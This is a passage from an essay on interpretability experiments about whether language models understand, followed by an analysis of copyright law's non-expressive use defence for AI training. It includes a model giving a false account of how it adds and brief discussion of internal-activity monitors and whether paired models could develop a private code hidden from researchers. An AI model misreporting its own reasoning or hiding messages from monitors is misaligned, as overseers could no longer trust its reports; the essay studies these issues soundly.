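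This map describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They then recorded the California features from a parallel sentence about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

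Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for such claims, because the test does not depend on the explanation. If the Texas features had stood for, say, cities in the south, swapping them would probably not have produced the capital of California. Šekrst and Geld add that the features still belong to the substitute model, even though the answer comes from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes that capture a small part of what the model does.

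In the same study, researchers tested whether a state stands for a word or for its meaning. They asked Haiku in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active in all three languages. They then changed one part of the task at a time. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English sentence, made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language changed only the language of the answer.

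A feature that stood for an English word could not have produced these results. But the swap worked only when the synonym features were about four times as strong as in an ordinary sentence, so the experiment is clearer evidence of what these states can do than of what they normally do. English also has some advantage, since the shared features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" than on words in other languages.

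Other states do seem to stand for words. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" when the text concerns either the author of the fourth Gospel or a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron tracks the name they share. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact in a model is therefore rarely a single entry that someone could find and delete.

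### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Haiku's answer about Dallas was one word long, but with a poem, researchers can test whether a model can represent a word it has not yet written and use it to choose the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

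A poet could write such a line by improvising, choosing words that make sense and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by settling on "rabbit" first and building the line around it. The researchers expected the model to improvise, because models are trained to predict one token at a time.

1. They traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that had promoted it. Several important ones were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit".
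2. They changed these features at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". Activating a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, produced a line ending in "green".
3. They repeated the change at other positions in the text. It affected the ending only when they made it at the line break.
4. They examined the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features had promoted features for making comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model chose wording that led to "habit" instead.
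5. They activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the model ended its line with the word they had chosen.

One poem began with the moon casting its gentle light, and Haiku's second line originally ended with "night". When the researchers changed the planned word to "green", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and when they changed it to "rabbit", it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. Both new lines are grammatical and suit the scene, but neither rhymes. The sound of the first line therefore seems to affect the ending mainly through the choice of planned word. In another poem, activating "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare". A feature that represented only the spelling of "rabbit" would be unlikely to do that, though this is only one example.

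The third step is important because it showed that the features for "rabbit" affected the line's ending only when they were active at the line break, where they also changed the words in between. If these features raised the chance of "rabbit" wherever they were active, there would be no reason to speak of a plan. Improvisation explains neither the dependence on position nor the change in the intervening words.

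The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their substitute lacked features for some words or because the model sometimes improvises. *What's the plan?* (2026), a comparison of several language models, reports planning mechanisms similar to those in Haiku, and Anthropic researchers later found evidence of planning in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The plan covers only one line and one word. Whether choosing a word to make a rhyme amounts to an intention depends on more than the existence of the planned word.

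### One state in many tasks

Haiku uses some of the same machinery for addition in written sums and in texts where no sum is written. When it adds 36 and 59, one of the features involved responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues looked for other texts that activated this feature. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had begun at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. In the references of a scientific article, it was active just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

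The reference list has no explicit sign that it contains a sum, so the model had to detect that addition was appropriate and select which numbers to add. It then used the same feature as in ordinary arithmetic. A list of memorised sums or citations would not have this structure. The researchers couldn't explain how the model detects so many different occasions for adding.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens to look for internal states that many tasks share. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the internal activity affects the model's chance of producing each word, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. Applied to a particular state, the lens lists words that the state generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not it says them. When Claude Sonnet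 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at the appropriate moments, although neither word appeared in the request or the answer.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a single state for France that the model uses to answer questions about the country's capital, currency and continent. Consistent use requires this pattern. When the researchers blocked the whole set of such states, the model could still parse its input and write fluently, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

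If a model can still write fluently after losing these states, fluent writing is poor evidence that they are present. A reader of a smooth paragraph can't tell whether the model drew on a state for France or produced the paragraph by more automatic means. This is a practical reason to look inside the model, and it gives some support to those who distrust fluency. However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

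### Translating internal activity into English

Tracing features by hand takes a lot of work for each sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that produces readable descriptions automatically. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a vector of internal activity in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the vector.

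The researchers scored the recovery on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 is perfect. Before the main training, they taught the verbaliser to write in English using summaries of the text that had produced each vector, and scores were 0.3 to 0.4. After the main training, they reached 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers then paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French to test whether the two copies had developed a private code in which the English words didn't have their normal meanings. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

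They then repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited them, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activity at the line break. The model then wrote of the hunger of "a ferocious mouse". The change worked about half the time and sometimes produced muddled lines, such as one with a mouse in the house of a cat. This result is weaker evidence than the Haiku result in one respect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have promoted that word in general rather than changed a plan.

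The method has led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model produced any, which suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the request into English but left the answer in the original language.

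But many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check on claims about the model's own reasoning, which make the method interesting.

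Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the training goal. A description succeeds if it contains enough information to identify the right vector, even if it is false, just as a passport number identifies a traveller without describing her. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence against the worst version of this worry. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was unreliable for individual texts. Editing a description and observing the output shows that a state affects the answer, but not whether that state is a belief, an instruction or a tendency to say a certain word.

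A verbaliser might work out the nearby text and describe that, without reading anything the model had inferred. This is the usual objection, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls "text inversion". One answer is to test models that carry information missing from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Karvonen and colleagues did this with activation oracles, a related kind of system that answers questions about internal activity. The oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations.

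The same paper finds that some explanations draw on the verbaliser's own processing. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so if it detected "Dallas" in a vector, it could add "Texas" from its own knowledge. The description would then contain the step researchers hoped to find in the model under study. The swap to California ruled this out in the Dallas experiment.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how a network works, which has proved difficult, and towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For questions about meaning, these text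 descriptions are probably best used to suggest hypotheses that a causal intervention can then test.

### Where understanding fails

The experiments so far mostly concern cases in which a model succeeded. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for cases in which a model could explain a concept correctly but failed to apply it. The title refers to the painted villages that supposedly hid poverty from Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme requires alternate lines to rhyme. It then filled in a missing word in such a poem with one that didn't rhyme, and when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

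The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked each model to apply the concepts it had defined correctly. When the models had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, their failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. Guessing gets half of these questions wrong, so the models got about 28 per cent wrong. They failed about 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce an example or edit one.

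Arithmetic shows how such a gap can arise. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But one set of its internal features had estimated the total at about 92 while another had determined that it ended in 5, and the model had combined the two to get 95. It had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors. A model may likewise learn to define a rhyme scheme and learn to rhyme from different texts, with little connection between the two abilities.

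In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits accurately has learned the law behind them. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the next positions almost perfectly. The orbits were all generated with Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the square of the distance between them. The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the forces, and searched for the simplest formula that matched its answers. The formula did not resemble Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The model had apparently learned to predict orbits without relying on a single law.

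This was a small network trained only on orbits, so the result is not direct evidence about a language model that has read physics textbooks. The study also sets a high standard, because Johannes Kepler predicted the motions of planets before anyone had Newton's law, and he surely understood something about them. But it does show that accurate prediction doesn't prove a model has learned the underlying rule. Vafa and colleagues also adapted Othello models to reconstruct the board. The models often got it wrong but produced a board with the same legal next moves as the real one. A probe may therefore be able to read the whole board from a model's activity while the model relies most on the features that help it predict the next move.

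Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

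The score falls because models sometimes answer a question correctly and then fail on the same question or a slight variation. If a model either understood a question or didn't, repeating the question would hardly change its score. The lower figure does not mean that models lack the relevant concept in 14 per cent of cases, since a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get five in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the errors, so many of them were failures to see a picture correctly rather than to understand a text.

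### Whether people fail in the same way

Defenders of machine understanding can reply that people do all of this too. John Clement, in *Students' Preconceptions in Introductory Mechanics* (1982), asked engineering students to draw the forces on a coin while it was rising after a toss. Most drew an upward force, although gravity is the only significant force on the coin. They included most of the students who had already completed a mechanics course and could presumably state Newton's laws. Nobody concludes that these students understand nothing about physics. People are also poor at explaining their own skills. Many cyclists believe they turn left by steering left, but they first steer slightly right to make the bicycle lean.

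The reply defeats any argument that a single misapplied concept proves a complete lack of understanding. It also greatly weakens the argument from Haiku's false account of how it adds, since people also give false accounts of their own processes. It works less well against Mancoridis and colleagues, whose argument depends on the pattern of errors. An examiner can test a student on a few questions because people who answer those correctly tend to misunderstand the rest in a limited number of familiar ways. If a model's misunderstandings follow other patterns, the same questions are much weaker evidence of what it understands.

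Clement's students had a stable but wrong belief that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving, and this predicts their answers about coins, rockets and pendulums. Someone with a stable wrong belief should give answers that agree with each other. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this by asking models to produce an example of a concept, or something that was not an example, and later asking the same model to classify what it had written. On a scale where 0 is complete agreement and 1 is chance, the average inconsistency was 0.22 and the worst model scored 0.64, which a single mistaken definition would not explain.

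Two models that reason in writing before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had inconsistency scores of about 0.04 or less. The problem may therefore come partly from how a model combines what it has learned when it answers immediately, rather than from lacking the concept. This fits the view that a model is a mixture of mechanisms.

The comparison with people is still incomplete. Mancoridis and colleagues relied mainly on how exams for people work. A better test would give people the same tasks as the models, including classifying their own earlier examples. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy for people, but people also make slips when they answer many easy questions in a row. On present evidence, people sometimes fail in similar ways, but models probably also fail in ways that people don't.

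### Which kinds of understanding the results bear on

Tests of behaviour matter most for judging functional understanding. Current models have a great deal of it, but how much varies between tasks, so a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can apply a concept. Experiments inside models give a further reason, in some cases, to expect success on new texts. If a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas, it should also succeed with a Texan town that is rarely mentioned alongside Austin, whereas a model that has memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin may not.

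The internal experiments directly test representational understanding. The results on swapped U.S. states, opposites in three languages and planned rhymes are hard to explain unless some of a model's internal states track what a text is about and help to determine the output. Anyone who denies this has to dispute the interventions, not just point out that the model was trained to predict words. However, the evidence only supports claims about particular mechanisms in particular models. The model also used a shortcut to reach the Dallas answer, so even a single correct answer can come only partly from understanding in this sense.

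These results support conclusions about reference only when combined with a theory of reference. Replacing a model's internal state for Texas with its state for California would produce "Sacramento" whether those states stood for places or for the states' names and the words that usually appear with them. On Mollo and Millière's account, the experiments could form part of a case for reference, because they identify internal states that training may have preserved for tracking things in the world. The Othello model comes closest to meeting this condition, since its internal states tracked a board that its training text never described. None of these experiments would be enough for Harnad, because he requires an ability to pick things out with the senses.

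These experiments do not show whether models have experiential understanding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares its findings with conscious access in people, meaning the availability of information for reasoning and report, but explicitly takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. A system could use a state for "rabbit" to plan a line of verse, and report the plan when asked, without any subjective experience of reading the poem.

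## Non-expressive use in copyright law and what it assumes about the machine

The evidence from inside language models matters to copyright law only if the legal defence of training depends on what happens inside them. The most developed defence is the theory of non-expressive use, which Sag has worked on since 2009. Non-expressive use is copying that communicates none of a work's expression to people, as when a search engine copies a web page to build an index. Sag developed the theory for such technologies and later applied it to generative AI.

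### Sag's argument

Sag begins with what copyright protects and derives a rule about fair use from it:

1. Copyright protects an author's original expression. It leaves facts, ideas and techniques free, and it does not forbid copying as such.
2. Copyright exists mainly to stop people communicating that expression to new audiences without permission or payment.
3. Fair use should therefore allow copying that does not, in substance, threaten the author's control over such communication.
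4. A non-expressive use communicates none of the original expression to a new audience, so it cannot directly substitute for the work.
5. Non-expressive uses are therefore generally fair.
6. Training a generative model is a non-expressive use if the model, in its ordinary operation, does not reproduce original expression from the training data.

The second premise needs the most support, because the Copyright Act gives authors a right to reproduce their work without mentioning any audience. Sag points out that the rights of public performance and public display do mention the public. Courts decide whether one work infringes another by asking how similar the two would seem to an ordinary observer, and they rarely find infringement on the basis of an unpublished draft. When freelance journalists sued over electronic databases of their articles, the Supreme Court considered how the articles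 appeared to users, not how the computer stored them. These examples make the premise plausible but don't prove it, because Congress listed reproduction separately from the rights that involve an audience.

Sag wants such a principle because judges would otherwise have to weigh all the social harms and benefits of a technology. A ruling on training might then depend on whether the judge put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent or 0.00001 per cent. Sag thinks copyright law should leave such questions to others, so he deliberately leaves alignment researchers' worries out of the theory.

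Sag argues that three of the four fair use factors favour non-expressive use. Its purpose differs greatly from the author's. Copying whole works is reasonable when the copies are only a step in an analysis. The use also does no harm that copyright recognises, because nobody gets the work from it. Publishers reply that they lose the fee they could have charged for a training licence. Sag calls this circular, since anyone who relies on fair use could have paid for a licence instead.

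Sag acknowledges that a court might still rule against a developer that took books from pirate libraries or ignored a website's instructions to automated visitors. The theory also no longer applies to the training if ordinary use of the model produces infringing text. In that case, according to Sag's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2023), there is "no obvious fair use rationale to replace it", except perhaps for non-commercial research.

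### The cases behind the theory

The earliest of Sag's main cases is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, an independent game developer, wanted to make cartridges that would work in Sega's console. It copied the code of three Sega games and translated it into a form that programmers could read, to find out how a cartridge communicates with the console. Copyright did not protect the instructions that passed between cartridge and console, because they were functional, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the copying was fair use. But as Brauneis notes in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024), the court rejected Accolade's broader argument that copying on the way to a finished product infringes only if the product itself resembles the original. Accolade therefore still needed the fair use defence.

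In *iParadigms* (2009), students sued the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking service, for keeping copies of their papers to compare with later ones. The Fourth Circuit found fair use and called the copying "completely unrelated to expressive content". This description is odd, because a plagiarism detector matches the words students chose and the order they put them in. The trial judge was more careful, saying the company made no use of the papers' creative content beyond comparing them with other works. The software used the students' expression, but to detect copying, not to supply essays to readers.

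Two later cases involved scanning library books. In *HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit held that libraries could make a searchable database of whole books, because the result of a word search had little or no resemblance to the text. In *Google Books* (2015), the same court approved Google's scanning of millions of books for a similar purpose. Google also let researchers chart how word use had changed, such as when writers began to treat "the United States" as singular. It also showed users short snippets, which do communicate some of the books' expression. Sag therefore treats the scanning as non-expressive and the snippets as an ordinary transformative use, too brief to replace the book.

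A use can be fair even when it is expressive. The libraries in *HathiTrust* also gave complete digital books to people whose disabilities prevented them from reading print. These readers received all of the books' expression, and the court did not consider the use transformative. It still found the use fair because publishers had done so little to serve these readers.

Sag finds further support in cases that defendants lost. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and made them searchable, but it also let subscribers watch and share clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit ruled against it in 2018 because the clips were long enough to replace the programmes. Fox News, the plaintiff, did not appeal against the trial judge's ruling that copying for search alone was fair. Similarly, when the Associated Press sued the monitoring service Meltwater, it challenged the long extracts from news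 articles that subscribers received, but not Meltwater's copying to produce statistics about the news.

In comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Motion Picture Association objected that courts have never said there is a doctrine of non-expressive use. It said they instead ask whether a use is transformative, and treat the answer as one consideration among several. Sag concedes that the courts did not use the label, but offers the doctrine as the best explanation of their decisions. Other explanations also fit the same cases. A judge could say that Accolade won because the code it needed was functional, and that Google won because a search engine provides information about books. Neither reason extends easily to a system that writes new stories. Sag's principle does, but only if it doesn't matter that the system's output is expressive.

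### Three arguments with one name

People who call training non-expressive may be making any of three arguments. The audience argument is that no person receives the author's expression. The extraction argument is that training takes only what copyright leaves free, such as facts and general patterns of language. The comprehension argument is that the machine does not read or understand the text, so processing it does not use the expression.

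Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, similarly distinguishes three meanings of "expression". Constitutive expression is any creative choice that counts towards a work's protection, such as each deliberate misspelling in George Saunders's story *Fox 8*, which is narrated by a fox. Actionable expression is a combination of choices large enough that copying it would infringe. In a 1930 case, a film shared several choices with the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, including a secret romance between a Jewish and an Irish Catholic character and a quarrel between their fathers. Judge Learned Hand held that these were too few and too simple to infringe. Felt expression is the pleasure or other aesthetic reaction that a work produces in a person.

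Brauneis complains that Sag mixes these meanings. When Sag contrasts expression with facts and functional elements, he seems to mean constitutive expression. When he says that training is non-expressive as long as the outputs are not substantially similar to the originals, he must mean actionable expression. In 2019, he defined non-expressive use as copying that isn't intended to enable "human enjoyment, appreciation, or comprehension" of the expression, which sounds like felt expression.

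The complaint is partly justified. In the Senate testimony, Sag argues both that no one receives the expression and that what models learn is usually too abstract for copyright to protect. But the numbered argument depends only on the first claim. The second is a reason to expect that models' outputs won't communicate anyone's expression, and Sag accepts that the theory fails where they do. Some AI companies rely more on extraction, describing what their models learn as facts and statistics.

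People who rely on the comprehension argument are harder to find. Sag says that a model does not understand grammar or society when explaining how training works, and in the testimony he says so only in a footnote. None of the six steps depends on this claim. According to Brauneis, the law professor Amanda Levendowski does connect treating works as mere data with machines' inability to have aesthetic reactions.

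James Grimmelmann's *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016) is closer to the audience argument than to the one discussed here. Grimmelmann observed that American courts had concluded, almost by accident, that reading by computers doesn't count as infringement. He did not say that computers are unable to read, and he calls them literate in his title. He described a legal system that ignores reading unless a human does it. He found this result strange because it frees robots from limits that still apply to people, and he warned about where it leads.

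### When no person receives the expression

The audience argument does not depend on what the machine understands. If a novel's sentences never reached a reader, training a model on them would communicate none of them, even if the model formed a detailed semantic representation of every character and event. A simple program that understood nothing in the novel but emailed its chapters to subscribers would communicate all of its expression.

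The argument does assume that the model is not part of the audience. Sag's 2019 definition makes this explicit by referring to human enjoyment and comprehension. Functional or representational understanding would not make a model a human reader. If a model had experiential understanding and enjoyed novels, someone might argue that copyright should treat it as a reader. Sag makes a comparable concession about authors in the testimony. He says that other life forms should qualify for copyright if they can show that a work embodies their own original conceptions, but that such life forms are purely science fiction at present.

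Brauneis objects that human authors also learn from books without copying protected passages into their own, yet the law does not let them copy those books for free. If the only requirement were that the finished work not infringe, he says, a novelist who photocopied a whole library to learn from would have as good a defence as an AI company. On the audience argument, the two cases differ because the novelist reads the photocopies and so receives the authors' expression, whereas a training run needs no human reader.

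Brauneis replies that this difference should not matter to the law. Copyright exists to encourage learning as well as pleasure, and in 1790 Congress called its first copyright statute an act "for the encouragement of learning". He imagines an employer who gives workers a drug that stops them enjoying anything, then has them read unauthorised copies and write essays to order. If a lack of enjoyment made copying fair, the employer would owe the authors nothing.

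The example is a good objection to a rule based on enjoyment alone. It is less effective against Sag, because the drugged workers are still people who read and comprehend the books. The remaining disagreement is about policy, and no experiment on a language model could resolve it. Brauneis thinks courts should be wary of making it cheaper to train a machine than to educate a human author for the same work, and that today's authors should not have to help finance their own replacement. Sag thinks copyright law should not be used to settle such effects on employment.

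Japan has written a version of the audience argument into law. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, which parliament adopted in 2018, permits people to use a work in any way necessary if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. The article's examples include data analysis and computer processing in which no human perceives the expression. It does not permit uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

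The Japanese test concerns the purpose of the person who uses the work, so a court applying it would not need to know whether the model understands anything. A developer who trains a model to translate contracts is not using the works for enjoyment, even if the model represents every clause correctly. "Enjoy" here covers more than pleasure. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explains it as satisfying a reader's or viewer's intellectual or emotional needs, so someone who studies a dull textbook enjoys it in the legal sense, and Brauneis's drugged workers would probably count as enjoying the works too.

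In 2024 guidance, the agency said that Article 30-4 does not apply if a developer has a purpose of enjoyment alongside the technical one, for example when it trains a model further on a small set of works to produce output that reproduces their creative expression. This resembles Sag's exception for models that memorise. The main difference is that Japanese developers can rely on a statute, while American developers have to persuade a court that the principle is implicit in fair use.

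### What a model takes from its training text

The extraction argument is easier to test against evidence from inside the models, because it is a claim about what training puts there. Sag illustrates it by comparing some pictures of coffee cups from the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with one the model generated. The new cup was round and white with a single handle, like many others, but it did not closely resemble any he could find in the data. He concluded that the model had learned something general about coffee cups.

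Brauneis searched the same kind of training data for captions containing the word "cup". He found an Impressionist oil painting by Diane Leonard, a "coffee dragon" by Stanley Morrison and a surrealist sketch by Jacek Yerka of a castle in a tea cup. The captions named the artists, and some also named a style. A model trained to match pictures with such captions can reduce its error by learning how these artists paint as well as what a cup looks like. Sag's comparison shows that one output was generic, but it doesn't show that the model learned only generic things. The same reasoning applies to text, since learning an author's habits of style can help a model predict the author's next word.

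Evidence that models represent meaning helps, in one respect, the argument that training extracts ideas rather than expression. The Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the features for opposites that worked in three languages, are not tied to any author's wording. They seem to correspond to facts and concepts, which copyright does not protect. The argument would be weaker for a system that tracked only which words follow which, because copyright most directly protects an author's words and their order. Memorising a text is the clearest way to take its expression, and it requires no understanding. Someone who makes the extraction argument therefore has little reason to insist that a model only processes statistics about words.

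But an abstract representation can also capture something that copyright protects, such as a fictional character. An image model trained on many pictures labelled "Snoopy" learns the features they share, which are the ones that make the character recognisable. Sag calls this the Snoopy problem. The more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, a model that connected all the ways Snoopy can appear would have conceptual understanding of him, and it could use this to draw an infringing picture.

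The extraction argument is therefore too broad as a general claim about training. It may hold for a fact that many books repeat but fail for a memorised poem or a famous character. Sag accepts this for memorised works, saying that training is not a non-expressive use of the memorised expression.

### The Copyright Office's answer

The U.S. Copyright Office addressed the theory in its report on training, which it released in a version marked "pre-publication" on 9 May 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the release came one day after the Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress and one day before it reportedly dismissed the head of the Office. No final version had appeared by July 2025, when HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) said it was unclear how far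 the report would become the Office's policy. The report does not bind courts, but judges can adopt its reasoning.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative". A model that corrects grammar and translates emails has little in common with a copy of *The Big Sleep*. How transformative the training is depends on how the developer uses the model. The Office placed a language model that moderates online content near the most transformative end of the range. It placed an image model further trained on an animated series to draw the characters near the least transformative end. Training a model on sound recordings to make new recordings for the same listeners is at best "modestly transformative".

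But the Office rejected the argument that a non-expressive purpose makes training inherently transformative. It reasoned that language models, whose training examples can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, absorb how authors select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". It also said that nobody can fairly call the training non-expressive when people use the resulting model to generate expressive content, or when the model might reproduce protected expression.

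The first reason addresses the extraction argument but not the audience argument, because a model can absorb an author's arrangement of words without passing it on to anyone. The second reason does address the audience argument. Sag agrees that training loses its protection if the model reproduces the originals, but he disagrees about new expression, which he has described as a sign that "the system is working". To him, a model that writes a story resembling no existing one has communicated no author's expression. The Office considers the training expressive already if its purpose is to write stories. It relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which it read as requiring courts to consider the ultimate goal of copying as well as the act itself. Sag and the Office disagree about which purposes matter, and neither position requires a view on whether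 the model understands stories.

### A footnote about rhyme

The Office supported its statement about selection and arrangement with footnote 268, which cites three technical works. One describes the Pile, a training dataset, and says that books are invaluable for coherent storytelling. Another, a 2003 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes an early language model that learned the distribution of word sequences. The third, a study by Lindsey and colleagues, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes.

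The footnote begins with "Cf.", which lawyers use for a source that supports a point by analogy rather than directly. The rhyme experiment is good evidence that some models arrange words for sound as well as grammar and meaning, but it does not show that the model took its plan from any particular poet, so the caution was appropriate. The researchers studied the mechanism that produced the rhyme and did not look for the poems from which the model had learned to rhyme. Many writers could have paired "grab it" with "rabbit", and none of them would hold a copyright in the pairing.

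The footnote therefore raises the question of whether a general skill of rhyming is protected expression or a technique anyone may learn. Brauneis counts the use of a particular rhyming pattern as one of a poet's expressive choices. A developer who wants a model to write verse cares about such choices, so in Brauneis's terms the training uses constitutive expression. Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues similarly in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* that training exploits works for their expressive content and that describing this as extracting information about them is misleading.

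Sag replies that copyright encourages readers to take artistic techniques from what they read. In the testimony he gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name users of image generators often type to get a certain look. Sag thinks the many imitations do Rutkowski real harm, but that the idea of owning a way of painting fire-breathing dragons is absurd. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, has also defended training as fair use.

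Sag is right about the skill itself. If the ability to rhyme belonged to the poets who taught it, every later poet would need their permission. Brauneis hardly disagrees, and accepts that copyright doesn't protect a single expressive choice on its own. The Copyright Office would refuse to register a design of evenly spaced white circles on a purple background, and a decision to rhyme alternate lines is no more substantial.

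The disagreement is about whether wanting to learn an unprotected skill excuses copying the book that teaches it, and Brauneis says it does not. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that the author of a book about bookkeeping had no exclusive right to the method it described. But the book itself remained under copyright, and Brauneis argues that nobody could have defended an unauthorised copy of it by saying that the method was free to use.

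Sag can answer with *Sega*, where a court allowed Accolade to copy protected code in order to reach unprotected information. A computer also has to make a copy to get what it needs. However, Accolade could learn how to communicate with Sega's console only from Sega's code. The Association of American Publishers told the U.S. Copyright Office that no single work is necessary for training, since developers can substitute others or pay for a licence. This weakens *Sega* as support for training, though a developer could reply that a capable model needs a very large number of works even if it needs none in particular. Interpretability can help show whether a model has learned a technique or stored a passage, but not whether learning the technique justified the copying.

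### Whether it matters that the machine reads

Whether the comprehension argument holds depends on what "understanding" means. The claim that a language model can't use a text correctly is false. The interventions on models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku are strong evidence against the claim that a model has no semantic representations. The claim that a model's words don't refer to anything depends on a disputed theory of reference. The most plausible version of the argument is that the model feels nothing when it processes a novel. This may well be true, although no experiment has established it.

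Even in that form, the claim does not determine how a court should rule. Brauneis assumes that computers have no aesthetic reactions and treats this as a reason against fair use. People who enjoy a book remember it, recommend it and perhaps buy the author's next one, which is part of what authors expect when they make their work public. A machine that gets no pleasure from the book does none of this. Brauneis starts from much the same fact about machines as Levendowski, but his conclusion favours authors.

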